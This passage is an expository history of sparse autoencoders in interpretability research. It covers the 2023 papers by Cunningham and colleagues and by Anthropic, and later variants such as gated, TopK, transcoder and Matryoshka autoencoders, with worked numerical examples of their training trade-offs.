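Cunningham and colleagues mainly studied the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. Their autoencoder has one matrix, $M$, whose rows are the dictionary directions $f_i$, each of length one:

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^T c = \sum_i c_i f_i$$

The encoder and decoder use the same weights (tied weights). The group chose this because they expected the direction that detects a feature to be nearly the same as the direction that defines it, and because tying halves the memory needed and leaves only one direction per feature to interpret. The loss is the usual one with penalty weight $\alpha$, without Conjecture's division by dictionary size.

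The triangle example used this kind of encoder, with $b$ set to zero. In practice, training always made the entries of $b$ negative, so a feature is active only when its product with $x$ passes a threshold. The threshold removes false alarms but makes the true coefficients too small. Suppose $b$ is −0.3 for a feature. If the feature is absent and interference gives a product of 0.2, the coefficient is 0, as it should be. If the feature is present alone at strength 1, the coefficient is 0.7. Because the detecting and defining directions both have length one, the network cannot scale that 0.7 back up, and the reconstruction is 30% short.

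The group trained each autoencoder on 5 to 50 million activations, in far less time than Yun and colleagues' solver had needed for a similar number. But they gave a different reason for preferring an autoencoder. In a post on future work by Logan Riggs, Ewart wrote that an autoencoder probably better reflects what the model itself might compute. He thought Yun's solver might still produce a better dictionary, and suggested using it to refine one that an autoencoder had learned.

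### Scores against four baselines

The paper gives GPT-4's descriptions for the first five features in the dictionary for layer 1 of Pythia-70M. The order is arbitrary, so nobody had picked them for quality:

| Description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of people's names, especially surnames | 0.33 |
| Actions by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
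| The number 5, and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

The five scores average 0.31, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. One is negative, which means its description was worse than an uninformative one. "Highly interpretable" in the paper's title therefore means more interpretable than the alternatives.

That comparison used 150 features per method at each layer, with dictionaries twice as large as the activation vector. Learned features scored far above raw dimensions, random directions, PCA and ICA in the early layers, but their advantage shrank with depth. At layer 4 ICA did about as well, and at layer 5, the last, the learned features were barely ahead. ICA was at a disadvantage because the group had only a slow implementation and ran it on about 4 million activations.

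The main score was the mixed one that had misled Cunningham in July, but the learned features still scored highest. They also scored highest on random passages alone, especially in the early layers, although all scores fell. The group also tested whether the activation threshold explained the gap. A PCA direction counts as active for half of all possible inputs, while a learned feature is active for far fewer, which might make the feature easier to describe. Limiting PCA and ICA to the same number of active directions per token as a learned dictionary closed only a small part of the gap.

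In the appendix, dictionaries with fewer directions than the residual stream has dimensions scored about as well for interpretability as overcomplete ones. So interpretable features do not by themselves show superposition, in which a layer holds more features than it has dimensions. The better argument for a large dictionary is that it reconstructs more of the activation with features of similar quality.

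The group also plotted sparsity against accuracy for many values of $\alpha$ and found a smooth curve, without the bend that Conjecture had looked for. Cunningham and colleagues took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break activations into sparse parts.

### Changing the model's answer

A readable feature may still play no part in the model's behaviour. Ewart tested whether features affect behaviour using a task called indirect object identification. The model reads that Alice and Bob went to a store and that Alice gave a snack to someone, and it should continue with "Bob". A second sentence has "Vanessa" in place of "Bob". Ewart wanted to find how few features must change in the first sentence before the model answers as it would for the second.

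The group ran Pythia-410M on both sentences and recorded the coefficients at one layer, $c$ for the first and $\bar{c}$ for the second. They then ran the first sentence again and replaced its activation $x$ at each token with

$$x' = x + \sum_{j \in F} (\bar{c}_j - c_j) f_j$$

Here $F$ is the set of features to change. An existing algorithm, Automated Circuit Discovery, ranked the features by how much each mattered to the result, and the group changed the top feature, then the top two, and so on. They measured success by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they differ more.

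At layer 11, the sparse dictionaries needed fewer and smaller changes than PCA to reach the same divergence. An autoencoder trained with $\alpha = 0$, and so with no pressure towards sparsity, did not show this advantage, which ties the result to sparsity and not to the autoencoder's design in general.

PCA still wins if enough components change. Write $x = \hat{x} + e$ for the first sentence and $\bar{x} = \hat{\bar{x}} + \bar{e}$ for the second, where $e$ and $\bar{e}$ are the parts that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Changing every feature gives

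$$x' = \bar{x} + (e - \bar{e})$$

However many features change, the difference between the two reconstruction errors stays in the activation. A full set of principal components reconstructs the activation exactly, so it leaves no remainder. Larger values of $\alpha$ make the reconstruction worse and leave more divergence after every feature has been changed.

The test averaged over only 50 examples of a single task, and PCA was the only other method tested. Cunningham and colleagues expected the result to carry over to similar tasks because they had trained the dictionary without any task in mind, but they said this needed more work.

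### Apostrophes and closing brackets

Riggs's case studies examine what activates a feature and how the feature affects the model's output. Feature 556 is active almost only on apostrophes, and its weaker activations are mostly on other punctuation. When the group removed it from the residual stream, the score for "s" as the next token, as in "let's", fell most. Two other features also respond to apostrophes, one in words like "I'll" and the other in words like "don't". The raw dimension that best represented apostrophes responded to them at high values, but to much else at lower ones.

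The group found the apostrophe feature by running a sentence through the model and seeing which features were strongest on an apostrophe. Two other features ranked above it, one that mostly read a raw dimension with unusual values and one that responded to apostrophes after O, as in "O'Brien". The examples show that the dictionary contains clean features, but give little evidence of how common they are.

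Cunningham and colleagues chose a feature in the last layer that leads the model to predict a closing bracket. They took 20 passages on which its activation was at least half its maximum, removed each feature of the previous layer in turn, and noted which removals weakened it most. Repeating this layer by layer produced a tree of causes, with earlier features for things that often come before a closing bracket, such as dates and acronyms. They also tried to predict such links between layers 4 and 5 directly from the model's weights, but found no meaningful connections.

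The bracket feature comes from the layer where the automated scores were weakest. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that features in late layers may be easier to explain by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 was never shown. That could explain some of the decline in scores, but one feature isn't enough to tell how much.

### What the dictionaries missed

When the group replaced the activations at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Its average uncertainty about the next token went from that of a choice among 25 equally likely tokens to that of a choice among 40. A model that computed with only what the dictionary captured would therefore be much worse than the original. In his post on future work, Riggs reported that training the autoencoder to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations reduced this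 loss in performance but made the reconstruction somewhat less accurate.

Dictionaries were harder to train on MLP layers than on the residual stream. In the residual stream, they could be at least four times as large as the activation vector before features began to die. When a dictionary had twice as many features as an MLP layer had neurons, sometimes fewer than half were active enough to score, so the live features did not outnumber the neurons. Using separate encoder and decoder weights kept more features alive, and the group planned to restart dead ones during training.

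The paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024, with Huben rather than Cunningham listed first. By May 2024 Cunningham was at Anthropic and had co-written *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. MATS counted 1,062 citations of the 2023 paper by August 2026.

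Opinions differed on how much the paper had proved. Zhang and colleagues at the Long-Term Future Fund counted the sparse autoencoder work by this group and by Anthropic among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. An unnamed senior researcher who read a draft objected strongly, arguing that Anthropic's paper gave other researchers enough evidence to justify building on the method, but that this one did not.

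## Anthropic's Towards Monosemanticity, October 2023

Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* on 4 October 2023, a few weeks after the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. The team had by then tried all three remedies it proposed in *Toy Models of Superposition*: training sparse networks, applying dictionary learning to ordinary ones, and combining the two.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), a set of informal notes, reports that scattered experiments on real models had been interesting but inconclusive. Some decompositions had suggested simple explanations of what a model was representing, but the researchers could not tell whether the decompositions had found the model's real components or were only "a convenient lens which might reveal some features while obscuring others". The team was building the infrastructure for one large, systematic attempt at dictionary learning,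 and expected to lose much of their confidence in the approach if it failed.

### Why sparse networks still had ambiguous neurons

Training a network without superposition had looked like the cleanest remedy. The team expected such a network to predict text worse than an ordinary one, but thought it would still be very useful for research. Brian Chen ran the experiments. In some of them, the pressure towards sparsity was so strong that only one neuron was active at a time. Superposition is impossible in that case because neurons never combine, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things.

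Chen then found a small example that explains why. Suppose a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and the data has four equally likely features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one feature is present at a time, and each is followed by its own token. The model's prediction can depend only on whether the neuron is on. Language models train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. This loss is zero when the model is certain and correct, ln 2 when it splits its probability evenly between the correct token and one other, and ln 3 when it splits it evenly among the correct token and two others.

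| Neuron is on for | Loss when it is on | Loss when it is off | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| A | 0 | 1.10 | 0.82 |
| A and B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| A, B and C | 1.10 | 0 | 0.82 |

An on-or-off signal carries the most information when it splits the data into equal halves. Marking a single feature splits the data unevenly, so training favors the neuron with two meanings.

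The result depends on how common the features are. If A made up half of the data and the other three a sixth each, marking A alone would give a loss of 0.55 and marking A and B a loss of 0.61, so the neuron with one meaning would have the lower loss. Few properties of text are that common. Arabic script, for instance, accounts for 0.13% of the tokens in the team's training data, and a neuron that was on only for Arabic would carry almost no information about other text.

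A dictionary could not repair such a network afterwards, because the neuron's output is the same for A and for B and the difference between them is lost. Superposition keeps that difference in a form that a dictionary may be able to recover.

The loss function matters too. If the model instead minimised the squared distance between its predicted probabilities and the correct answer, the average error would be 0.5 whether the neuron marked one feature or two, so training would not favour merging them. Bricken and colleagues point out that their autoencoders do minimise a squared error, so the learned dictionary need not have the problem they found in the sparse language models.

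An example with one neuron and four features is much simpler than a language model, and it is persuasive mainly because Chen's trained networks behaved the same way. In earlier work at Anthropic, an activation function called SoLU made some neurons easier to interpret but apparently made others harder. Adam Jermyn and colleagues found a task on which networks whose neurons each represented one feature reached the same loss as networks whose neurons mixed several. This suggested that training could be steered towards the first kind, but the equal loss turned out to be peculiar to that task.

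### The case for a weaker solver

The remaining option was to use dictionary learning on an ordinary network. The team tried several classical solvers and reported significant problems with overfitting. It chose a sparse autoencoder, which Conjecture had also tried, and gave two reasons for the choice.

Towards Monosemanticity gave scale as one reason for using a sparse autoencoder. A model trained on a large and varied body of text probably has many rare features, and finding them takes a very large number of activations. A trained encoder processes each activation in one step.

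The other was that a classical solver might be too strong. If detecting a pattern in the activations takes a long search, the rest of the network probably can't detect it, so the pattern probably plays no part in what the network computes. Each unit of a sparse autoencoder's encoder, like a neuron in an MLP layer, multiplies its input by weights, adds an offset and applies a ReLU. Because the encoder is about as powerful as the network's own layers, it should miss such patterns.

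Bricken and colleagues add that recovering sparse coefficients exactly is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time, and that the network certainly isn't solving the problem exactly. This part of the argument is weaker than it sounds, because the classical methods don't solve the exact problem either. They solve an easier version, as FISTA does, or pick directions greedily. It is still plausible that many rounds of search can find things that one layer cannot, but the paper presents this as a concern, not a finding.

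Robert Huben, one of Cunningham's co-authors, compared the two papers point by point in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023). In a comment under the post, Aidan Ewart wrote that Anthropic had found FISTA's dictionaries worked less well than those learned by autoencoders, although FISTA can reconstruct activations more accurately at the same sparsity. If this second-hand account is right, doing better on the training objective did not produce better features.

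In May, Anthropic had also given a reason against autoencoders, describing them as more fragile than the classical methods and more sensitive to their settings. Much of what the October paper adds to the method is a way to train autoencoders reliably.

### Training the autoencoders

The team chose a transformer with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons, and called it in some sense the simplest language model that they "profoundly don't understand". A single layer also makes a feature's effects easy to compute, because the MLP output feeds almost directly into the prediction of the next token. Huben estimates that the model has only about 200,000 parameters, excluding the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back, compared with 19 million and 300 million for the two Pythia models. The team trained it on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text. This is far more than such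 a small network needs, but they hoped the extra training would make its features cleaner.

To get training data for the autoencoders, the Anthropic researchers ran the model on 40 million passages and kept 250 activations from each, or 10 billion in all. They shuffled these and used just over 8 billion, each only once, because repeating data gave worse results. More data made the features look sharper and easier to interpret. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features and did most of their analysis on one with 4,096, which they labelled A/1.

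Their encoder and decoder have separate weights, which lets the encoder keep similar features from triggering one another. Suppose that two related features have the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). If the encoder reuses these directions and only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the dot products with the input are 1 and 0.8, so the second feature seems strongly active as well. An offset of −0.8 on the second product would correct this, but it would also cut the second feature's coefficient from 1 to 0.2 when only that feature is active. An encoder with its own weights can instead use (1, −1.33) and (0, 1.67), which tilt away from each other. The products are then 1 and 0 when only the first feature is active, and 0 and 1 when only the second is. Bricken and colleagues found this kind of tilt in three features for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits.

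The Anthropic team also subtracted a learned offset from each activation and added it back at the end. Without this step, their autoencoders failed on artificial data that had its own offset.

The last important change deals with dead units, which had left Cunningham and colleagues with too few live features on MLP layers. Bricken and colleagues restarted theirs at four points early in training:

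1. After 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 steps, they looked for units that had not been active in the last 12,500 steps, or about 100 million activations.
2. They measured the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 random activations and picked one for each dead unit, with a probability proportional to the square of the loss. An activation with three times the loss of another was nine times as likely to be picked.
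3. They pointed the dead unit's decoder direction at the chosen activation. They pointed its encoder weights the same way but made them only a fifth as long as those of a typical live unit, so that the restarted unit would respond weakly and disturb the others little.

In A/1, 168 of the 4,096 units were dead at the end and another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million. That leaves 3,636 usable features, or about seven per neuron.

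Like Conjecture, the team had looked for a metric that would identify the right settings. In May they proposed measuring the total information needed to write down both the dictionary and the coefficients. A larger dictionary takes more information to write down, but it makes the coefficients sparser, so they take less. On artificial data, the best trade-off between this total and the reconstruction error came when the dictionary size matched the true number of features. On the transformer, the measure did not track how readable or how sparse the features were, and some runs with hundreds of features active per token scored better than much sparser ones. The team relied instead on reading features, counting the live ones, monitoring the reconstruction error and testing changes on artificial data.

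### What the features respond to

The paper's most detailed example is a feature for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, rising from 25% where it is barely active to 98% where its value is above 5. The feature's direction is spread over many neurons, 27 of which have a weight of at least 0.1. The neuron whose activity most resembles the feature's responds to a mixture of non-English languages. When the researchers removed the feature, the model's predictions of Arabic tokens got worse. When they held it at its maximum, the model wrote Arabic after a list of the numbers from one to ten.

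Bricken and colleagues say they picked this feature and three others because they were easy to check. To judge typical features, Jermyn rated 412 samples from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were features and which were neurons. Each sample came from one band of activity, from barely active to strongest, because many neurons seem to have a single meaning if one reads only their strongest examples. He scored each sample out of 14, based on his confidence in an explanation, how well it fit the texts and the tokens that the feature made more likely, and how specific it was.

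Two automated tests used Anthropic's model Claude 2. In the first, the usual automated interpretability score, Claude predicted each feature's activity on 60 nine-token excerpts, and features again did better than neurons. In the second, Claude used its explanation of a feature to judge whether the feature would make a given token more likely to come next.

| Test | Features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
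| Human rating out of 14, median | 12 | 0 |
| Judging which tokens become more likely, average accuracy (guessing gives 50%) | 74% | 58% |
| Correlation with the best match in a second transformer, median | 0.72 | 0.46 |

The human ratings show the largest gap, but they come from one person, who was also an author of the paper.

The team also ran a control that makes the automated scores harder to interpret. They shuffled the numbers inside each of the transformer's weight matrices, which destroys whatever it has learned, and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled network's activations. In the test of predicted activity, the shuffled network's features had a higher median score than the real network's. Many of them responded to a single token, such as "file", wherever it occurred, which made them easy to describe. In the test on the next token, the shuffled network's features scored 50%,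 the same as guessing, and human raters also scored the real network's features higher.

A good score for predicted activity can therefore come from the text alone. This matters for the other 2023 paper, by Cunningham and colleagues, which relied mainly on a score of that kind. They compared their features with other directions in the same trained network, but not with a scrambled network. Their tests of the model's answers and of the apostrophe feature don't have this weakness, but they cover few features.

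To find out how much of the MLP layer the dictionary captured, Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. They compared how much this worsened the model's predictions with the effect of setting all the activations to zero. A/1 preserved 79% of the layer's contribution, and the largest dictionary 94.5%. They warn that these percentages are probably too high, because setting the activations to zero is an unusually bad baseline. They also expect each further percentage point to require many more features, most of them rare.

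### Feature splitting

The number of features for a given subject grew with the size of the dictionary. A dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, a dictionary of 4,096 had three, and a dictionary of 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one responded mostly to letters and another to digits. This distinction is useful to the model because the tokenizer joins neighbouring digits, so a single-digit token is never followed by another digit. The third feature puzzled the researchers until they decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text.

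In one of the larger dictionaries, more than a hundred features responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context, such as mathematics or physics. The L1 penalty encourages this, although one feature for "the" and one for physics would seem more natural. Suppose these two features have perpendicular directions of length one, and both are active at strength 1. Their sum has length 1.41. Describing it with two features gives a penalty of 2, while a single feature for "the in physics", pointing along the sum, gives a penalty of 1.41. This lower penalty requires a separate direction for every combination, so 100 words in 100 contexts would take 10,000 directions instead of 200. A larger dictionary has room for more of them.

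Bricken and colleagues accept that the penalty may explain some of the splitting, but suspect that some of it is real. A model with a dedicated feature for "the" in physics text could predict the nouns that follow more sharply than a model that added the usual effects of "the" to the usual effects of physics. If splitting is real, Conjecture's search for the correct dictionary size mattered less than it had seemed, because a small dictionary would give a coarse summary of the same features that a larger one separates.

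### The same features in a second network

The researchers trained a second transformer on the same text from a different random starting point, and a second autoencoder on its activations. For each feature in one autoencoder, they found the feature in the other whose activity correlated best with it over 41 million tokens. They compared activity because the two transformers have different neurons, which makes comparing the feature directions meaningless. The Arabic feature's best match had a correlation of 0.91. The median correlation was 0.72 for features and 0.46 for neurons, which is good evidence that the method does not produce arbitrary directions.

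The similarities between the two networks' features are weaker evidence that the features belong to the networks and not to the text, since both networks had read the same text. Comparing the features' effects on predictions might have settled this, but that was harder to do. The effects of the two Arabic features correlated at only 0.23, because each feature also slightly shifts the predictions for thousands of irrelevant tokens, more or less at random. In the most extreme case, a feature in each network responded to the abbreviated name of a scientific journal in citations. The two features' activity correlated at 0.98, but their effects correlated negatively, although both strongly raised the prediction of the full stop that comes next, which is the only relevant token.

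### Who did what

The paper has twenty-four authors, and a closing statement describes each one's contribution. Trenton Bricken first implemented sparse autoencoders at Anthropic and argued for using them. He and Adly Templeton then worked through the settings, devised a way to restart dead units and established how much the amount of data mattered. According to the statement, the other authors find it hard to convey how much work this took.

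Before that, many of the authors had tried classical methods and autoencoders on artificial problems and on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The statement names seven of them: Bricken, Templeton, Tristan Hume, Tom Henighan, Jermyn, Joshua Batson and Chris Olah. Much of this early work was a search for a way to measure whether dictionary learning had succeeded. Hume led the project first and then handed it to Henighan. Others built the infrastructure for training on billions of tokens, the pipeline for automated scoring, and a website where readers can browse the features of 90 dictionaries.

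### Nanda's replication

Anthropic invited outside researchers who had discussed its early results to comment on the paper. One of them, Neel Nanda, repeated the experiment and described it in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023). He used an open one-layer model with 2,048 neurons and trained dictionaries of 16,384 features, also eight per neuron, on 2 billion activations. Training took about 12 hours on one graphics card. His first few autoencoders failed because the L1 penalty was so strong that almost every feature died.

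The main results held up. Of the first eight features Nanda looked at, leaving out the very rare ones, six seemed interpretable, including one for headlines and one for phrases such as "and I". About 4% of features were close to being a single neuron, and 92% were spread over many neurons. The reconstruction preserved 92% of the MLP layer's contribution by Anthropic's measure. Nanda also reported that replacing every activation with the average one preserves 25%, which suggests the measure is generous.

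Nanda's encoder and decoder directions for the same feature had a median cosine similarity of only 0.5. In the example of two related features above, it is 0.6. Nanda took the difference between the directions as evidence that detecting a feature and representing it are different tasks, and that the encoder and decoder weights should not be tied. He mistakenly did not keep the decoder directions at length one, which may have affected his numbers.

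In Nanda's replication, about 60% of the features were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, compared with 11% dead or nearly dead in A/1. Almost all of these rare features had the same encoder direction, and an autoencoder trained from a different random start learned the same direction. He could not work out what it meant. When he forced a new autoencoder to avoid it, the rare features shared a different direction.

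A reader suggested that these rare features were dying units. A unit's weights change only when it is active, so the last stage of dying is very slow, and all such units would drift towards whichever direction the data activates least. Nanda found this persuasive. He thought the larger number of rare features might come from his simpler way of restarting units, which was to give them new random weights. Templeton, Batson and Henighan returned to his finding in a February 2024 note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability articles. They wrote that most features in very wide autoencoders ended up in this rare group, which made the group an obstacle to training larger dictionaries.

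### The two autoencoders side by side

The main design difference between the two 2023 papers was that Cunningham and colleagues tied the encoder and decoder weights, while Towards Monosemanticity kept them separate. Cunningham's group disagreed about tying. Ewart doubted that it was better, because separate weights let the encoder distinguish similar features. Huben found tied weights easier to explain and thought the existing measures of interpretability were too crude to settle the question. The group had found that tied weights did some harm on MLP layers but none on the residual stream, so each group's choice suited the layer it studied.

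Anthropic's language model was much smaller than the Pythia models, while its autoencoders saw between 160 and 1,600 times as many activations.

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layer studied | Mainly the residual stream | MLP layer |
| Language model | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, with 6 and 24 layers | Two one-layer transformers of their own |
| Encoder and decoder weights | Tied | Separate |
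| Training activations | 5 to 50 million | 8 billion |
| Dead units | No restarts | Restarted four times |
| Tests of readability | Automated scores, compared with raw dimensions, random directions, PCA and ICA | Human ratings and two automated tests, compared with neurons and a scrambled network |
| Tests of effect | Swapping features between two sentences, removing features, tracing causes through the layers | Removing features, holding them at a high value, following them from one token to the next |
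| Test of repeatability | None across separately trained models | Matching features in a second transformer |

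## Later variants found in parallel, and how well the method has held up

In October 2023, the same month as Anthropic's paper, two more groups published ways to split a network's activations into readable parts. Both were working on superposition and cited Conjecture's 2022 report, but neither used a sparse autoencoder as its main method.

### Codebooks and clusters

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, changed the network itself. They inserted codebooks, learned lists of vectors called codes, into the layers of a trained transformer. At each token, the codebook replaces the activation with the sum of the $k$ codes that have the highest cosine similarity to it. Each code is either on or off, so there are no coefficients. They then trained the network further to predict text through this bottleneck. When they fitted the codes without altering the network, as the autoencoder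 groups did, the results were much worse.

The first test used data with a known structure, generated by a machine with 100 states that moves at random from each state to one of ten others. A small transformer read the states as pairs of digits. Each MLP layer had only 128 neurons, but some codes stood for one of the 100 states and others for one of 686 combinations of a state and a digit. As detectors of states, the codes were 97.1% precise on average, compared with 70.5% for the best neurons. Replacing one state's MLP codes with another's made the network predict almost as if it were in the other state.

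Codebooks hurt performance more on real text. In a language model with 410 million parameters, adding them to the attention heads raised the loss from 2.41 to 2.74, about the same as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. But the codes did control the output. In a small model of children's stories, switching on the codes for fire raised the share of stories that mentioned fire from 2.5% to 100%.

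Tamkin and colleagues call the two language-model papers concurrent with theirs, though the groups overlapped. Tamkin did the work at Stanford, had moved to Anthropic by the time it appeared, and also co-wrote Anthropic's paper. Their design is closer to the Zürich group's 2018 sparse layer than to a sparse autoencoder, and it is used to explain a modified network rather than the original.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, applied questions from neuroscience to an image network. To score a direction, they took the five images on which it was strongest and used a program to measure how similar those images were. The program's scores matched human judgements reasonably well only in early layers, so they concentrated on one of those. They found directions with K-means, which sorts activations into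 clusters and takes the centre of each as a direction. This amounts to a dictionary method in which every activation uses exactly one entry.

Its directions scored higher than both the neurons and the autoencoder from Conjecture's report, averaging −0.0159 against the autoencoder's −0.0188 (closer to zero is better). The comparison may have been unfair to the autoencoder because it was trained on the same 50,000 activations 200 times, and Bricken and colleagues had found that repeating data made their autoencoders worse.

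At least four groups were therefore looking for interpretable directions instead of neurons that autumn, and two of them chose the sparse autoencoder.

### Repairing the shrunken coefficients

Once many people were using sparse autoencoders, they ran into the same faults. The L1 penalty makes coefficients too small, as the triangle example showed. With a penalty weight of 1 and a single feature of true strength 2, training minimises $(x-2)^2 + x$. The slope, $2(x-2) + 1$, is zero at $x = 1.5$, so the coefficient is a quarter too small. A weak feature disappears altogether. If the true strength is 0.4 and the coefficient cannot be negative, $(x-0.4)^2 + x$ is smallest at $x = 0$.

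In February 2024, Wright, a trainee under Lee Sharkey at MATS, gave the general rule in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*. If $d$ is the number of dimensions and $c$ the penalty weight, the coefficient of an isolated feature comes out too small by $cd/2$, whatever its true strength. Wright's test on Pythia-70M used a weight of 0.002 and 512 dimensions, so by this rule the coefficient would be about 0.5 too small.

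Two months later, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a fix in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). Their encoder has two parts. One decides which features are active, and the L1 penalty applies only to this part. The other estimates how strong the active features are. Because the penalty doesn't shrink this estimate, a feature of strength 2 can have a coefficient of 2. The gated version gave a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than the usual sparse autoencoders.

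Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), from the same month, listed shrinkage among the things still to improve and cited Wright's post as potentially helpful. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* instead dropped the L1 penalty. Its TopK autoencoders keep the $K$ largest coefficients for each activation and set the others to zero, much as the Zürich group's sparse layer had done. Gabriel Goh, who had used k-SVD to decompose captions in 2016, was a co-author.

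The timing is easy to explain, because Sharkey had described the fault publicly under Conjecture's report and anyone could derive it from the loss in two lines.

### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes the output of an MLP layer but not how the layer computed it. Tracing a feature back through the layer is hard because each feature is usually a mixture of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A transcoder instead learns to predict the layer's output from its input, through a wide, sparse hidden layer. It can therefore stand in for the MLP layer, and researchers can read the links between features from its weights.

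*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (June 2024) tested whether transcoder features were harder to interpret than autoencoder features. Of 50 transcoder features, 41 were interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 autoencoder features, a difference too small to favour either method.

The transcoder is an ambiguous case of parallel discovery. The June paper credits two earlier groups with having "proposed, but not explored" the idea, and the forum post that preceded it, *Transcoders enable fine-grained interpretable circuit analysis for language models*, calls transcoders "an occasionally-discussed variant of SAEs". One reader replied that their own group had planned to train the same thing that week. Had the post come out a month later, there might have been two papers. Most near-coincidences like this go unrecorded in the literature because the slower group changes its plans.

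### Absorption and the Matryoshka autoencoders

The best-documented parallel discovery after 2023 concerns a different fault. In *A Is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested many autoencoders on identifying a token's first letter, a task with a known answer. They found features that seemed to stand for one letter but did not activate on some tokens that began with it. For example, a feature for words beginning with E might miss "elephant" because a separate elephant feature has absorbed the information. Changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary did not fix this.

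Two groups proposed the same remedy within about a week of each other in late 2024. *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Nabeshima, 2024) describes a feature for female words in a dictionary of 300 features. In a dictionary of 1,000, the matching feature often did not activate on "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own features.

The sparsity penalty encourages this just as it encouraged separate features for "the" in physics and in mathematics. Suppose that "female" and "Lily" have perpendicular directions of length one, and that every occurrence of "Lily" contains both. The penalty is smaller if the Lily feature points along the sum of the two directions and the female feature stays off than if both features are used.

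A Matryoshka autoencoder, named after the Russian nesting dolls, trains several dictionaries at once. The smallest consists of the first few features, the next contains those and some more, and so on, and each has to reconstruct the activation on its own. The loss adds up all their errors. In the example, the smallest dictionary has only the female feature:

| Code for "Lily" | L1 penalty | Error with both features | Error with the female feature alone |
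|---|---|---|---|
| Both features active | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the merged feature active | 1.41 | 0 | 2 |

The last column counts only in the nested version. In that version, the merged code's error is 1 higher and its penalty, before weighting, is 0.59 lower, so the honest code has the lower total loss unless the penalty weight is above about 1.7.

Nabeshima trained on a small language model of children's stories and chose the sizes of the nested dictionaries at random for each batch. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, used five fixed sizes on Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. The absorption rate of their autoencoders stayed around 0.03, while the rate for comparable ordinary autoencoders rose to about 0.29 in the larger dictionaries. Reconstruction was worse, but the language model's predictions degraded no more than with ordinary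 autoencoders. Tests that used a few features as classifiers gave mixed results.

The two groups worked separately. Under Nabeshima's post, a commenter wrote that they had been working on something very similar, would publish it the following week, and wanted to coordinate. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda then stated that they had worked independently and in parallel, and added "we even used the same name!" Both groups took the name and the idea from Matryoshka representation learning, a 2022 technique for training vectors whose first few numbers are useful on their own, and applied it to the problem described in Chanin's paper. Bussmann's team thanked Tom White for first suggesting the combination.

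Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues soon merged their work into a joint paper, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), and decided the order of the two lead names by tossing a coin.

### Proteins

The method also spread to models that read proteins as strings of amino acids. *PairSAE* (2026) lists five groups that found interpretable features in protein language models with sparse autoencoders in 2024 and 2025. One of the earliest, *InterPLM* (2024), trained on five million protein sequences and expanded activations of 320 numbers into dictionaries of 10,240 features. Researchers have since matched such features to binding sites, structural motifs and other things biologists had already named. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes a dictionary of 16,384 features, all labelled by GPT-5 agents,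 for a protein model with six billion parameters.

By then the groups had a published method to follow, so the fact that they developed variants at the same time is weak evidence of independent invention, though it is good evidence that the method is easy to pick up. It does not show whether the features belong to the network or come from the method, because groups that use the same method also share its artefacts.

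### Features without training

The two teams of 2023 relied heavily on readability to argue that they had found something real. Bricken and colleagues had already seen a problem with this argument when features from their scrambled transformer got high automated interpretability scores. Klindt's group ran a similar check and found that K-means directions were more interpretable than neurons even in untrained image networks.

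In January 2025 Heap, Lawson and colleagues published *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. They trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights, and the automated interpretability scores were similar to those for trained models. Text is itself sparse, since any passage contains few of all possible words and topics, and a random network scrambles its input without destroying it. A dictionary can therefore recover a feature for "file" from a network that has learned nothing about files.

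Tests of a feature's effects are harder to pass by accident. Jack Lindsey at Anthropic took features from a four-layer transformer and either removed each one or doubled it wherever it was active. These changes hurt the model's predictions significantly more than control changes with similar statistics did. Lindsey called the results preliminary. They suggest that the features' directions matter to the network's predictions, though a direction can matter without being one of the units in which the network computes.

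### Different runs, different dictionaries

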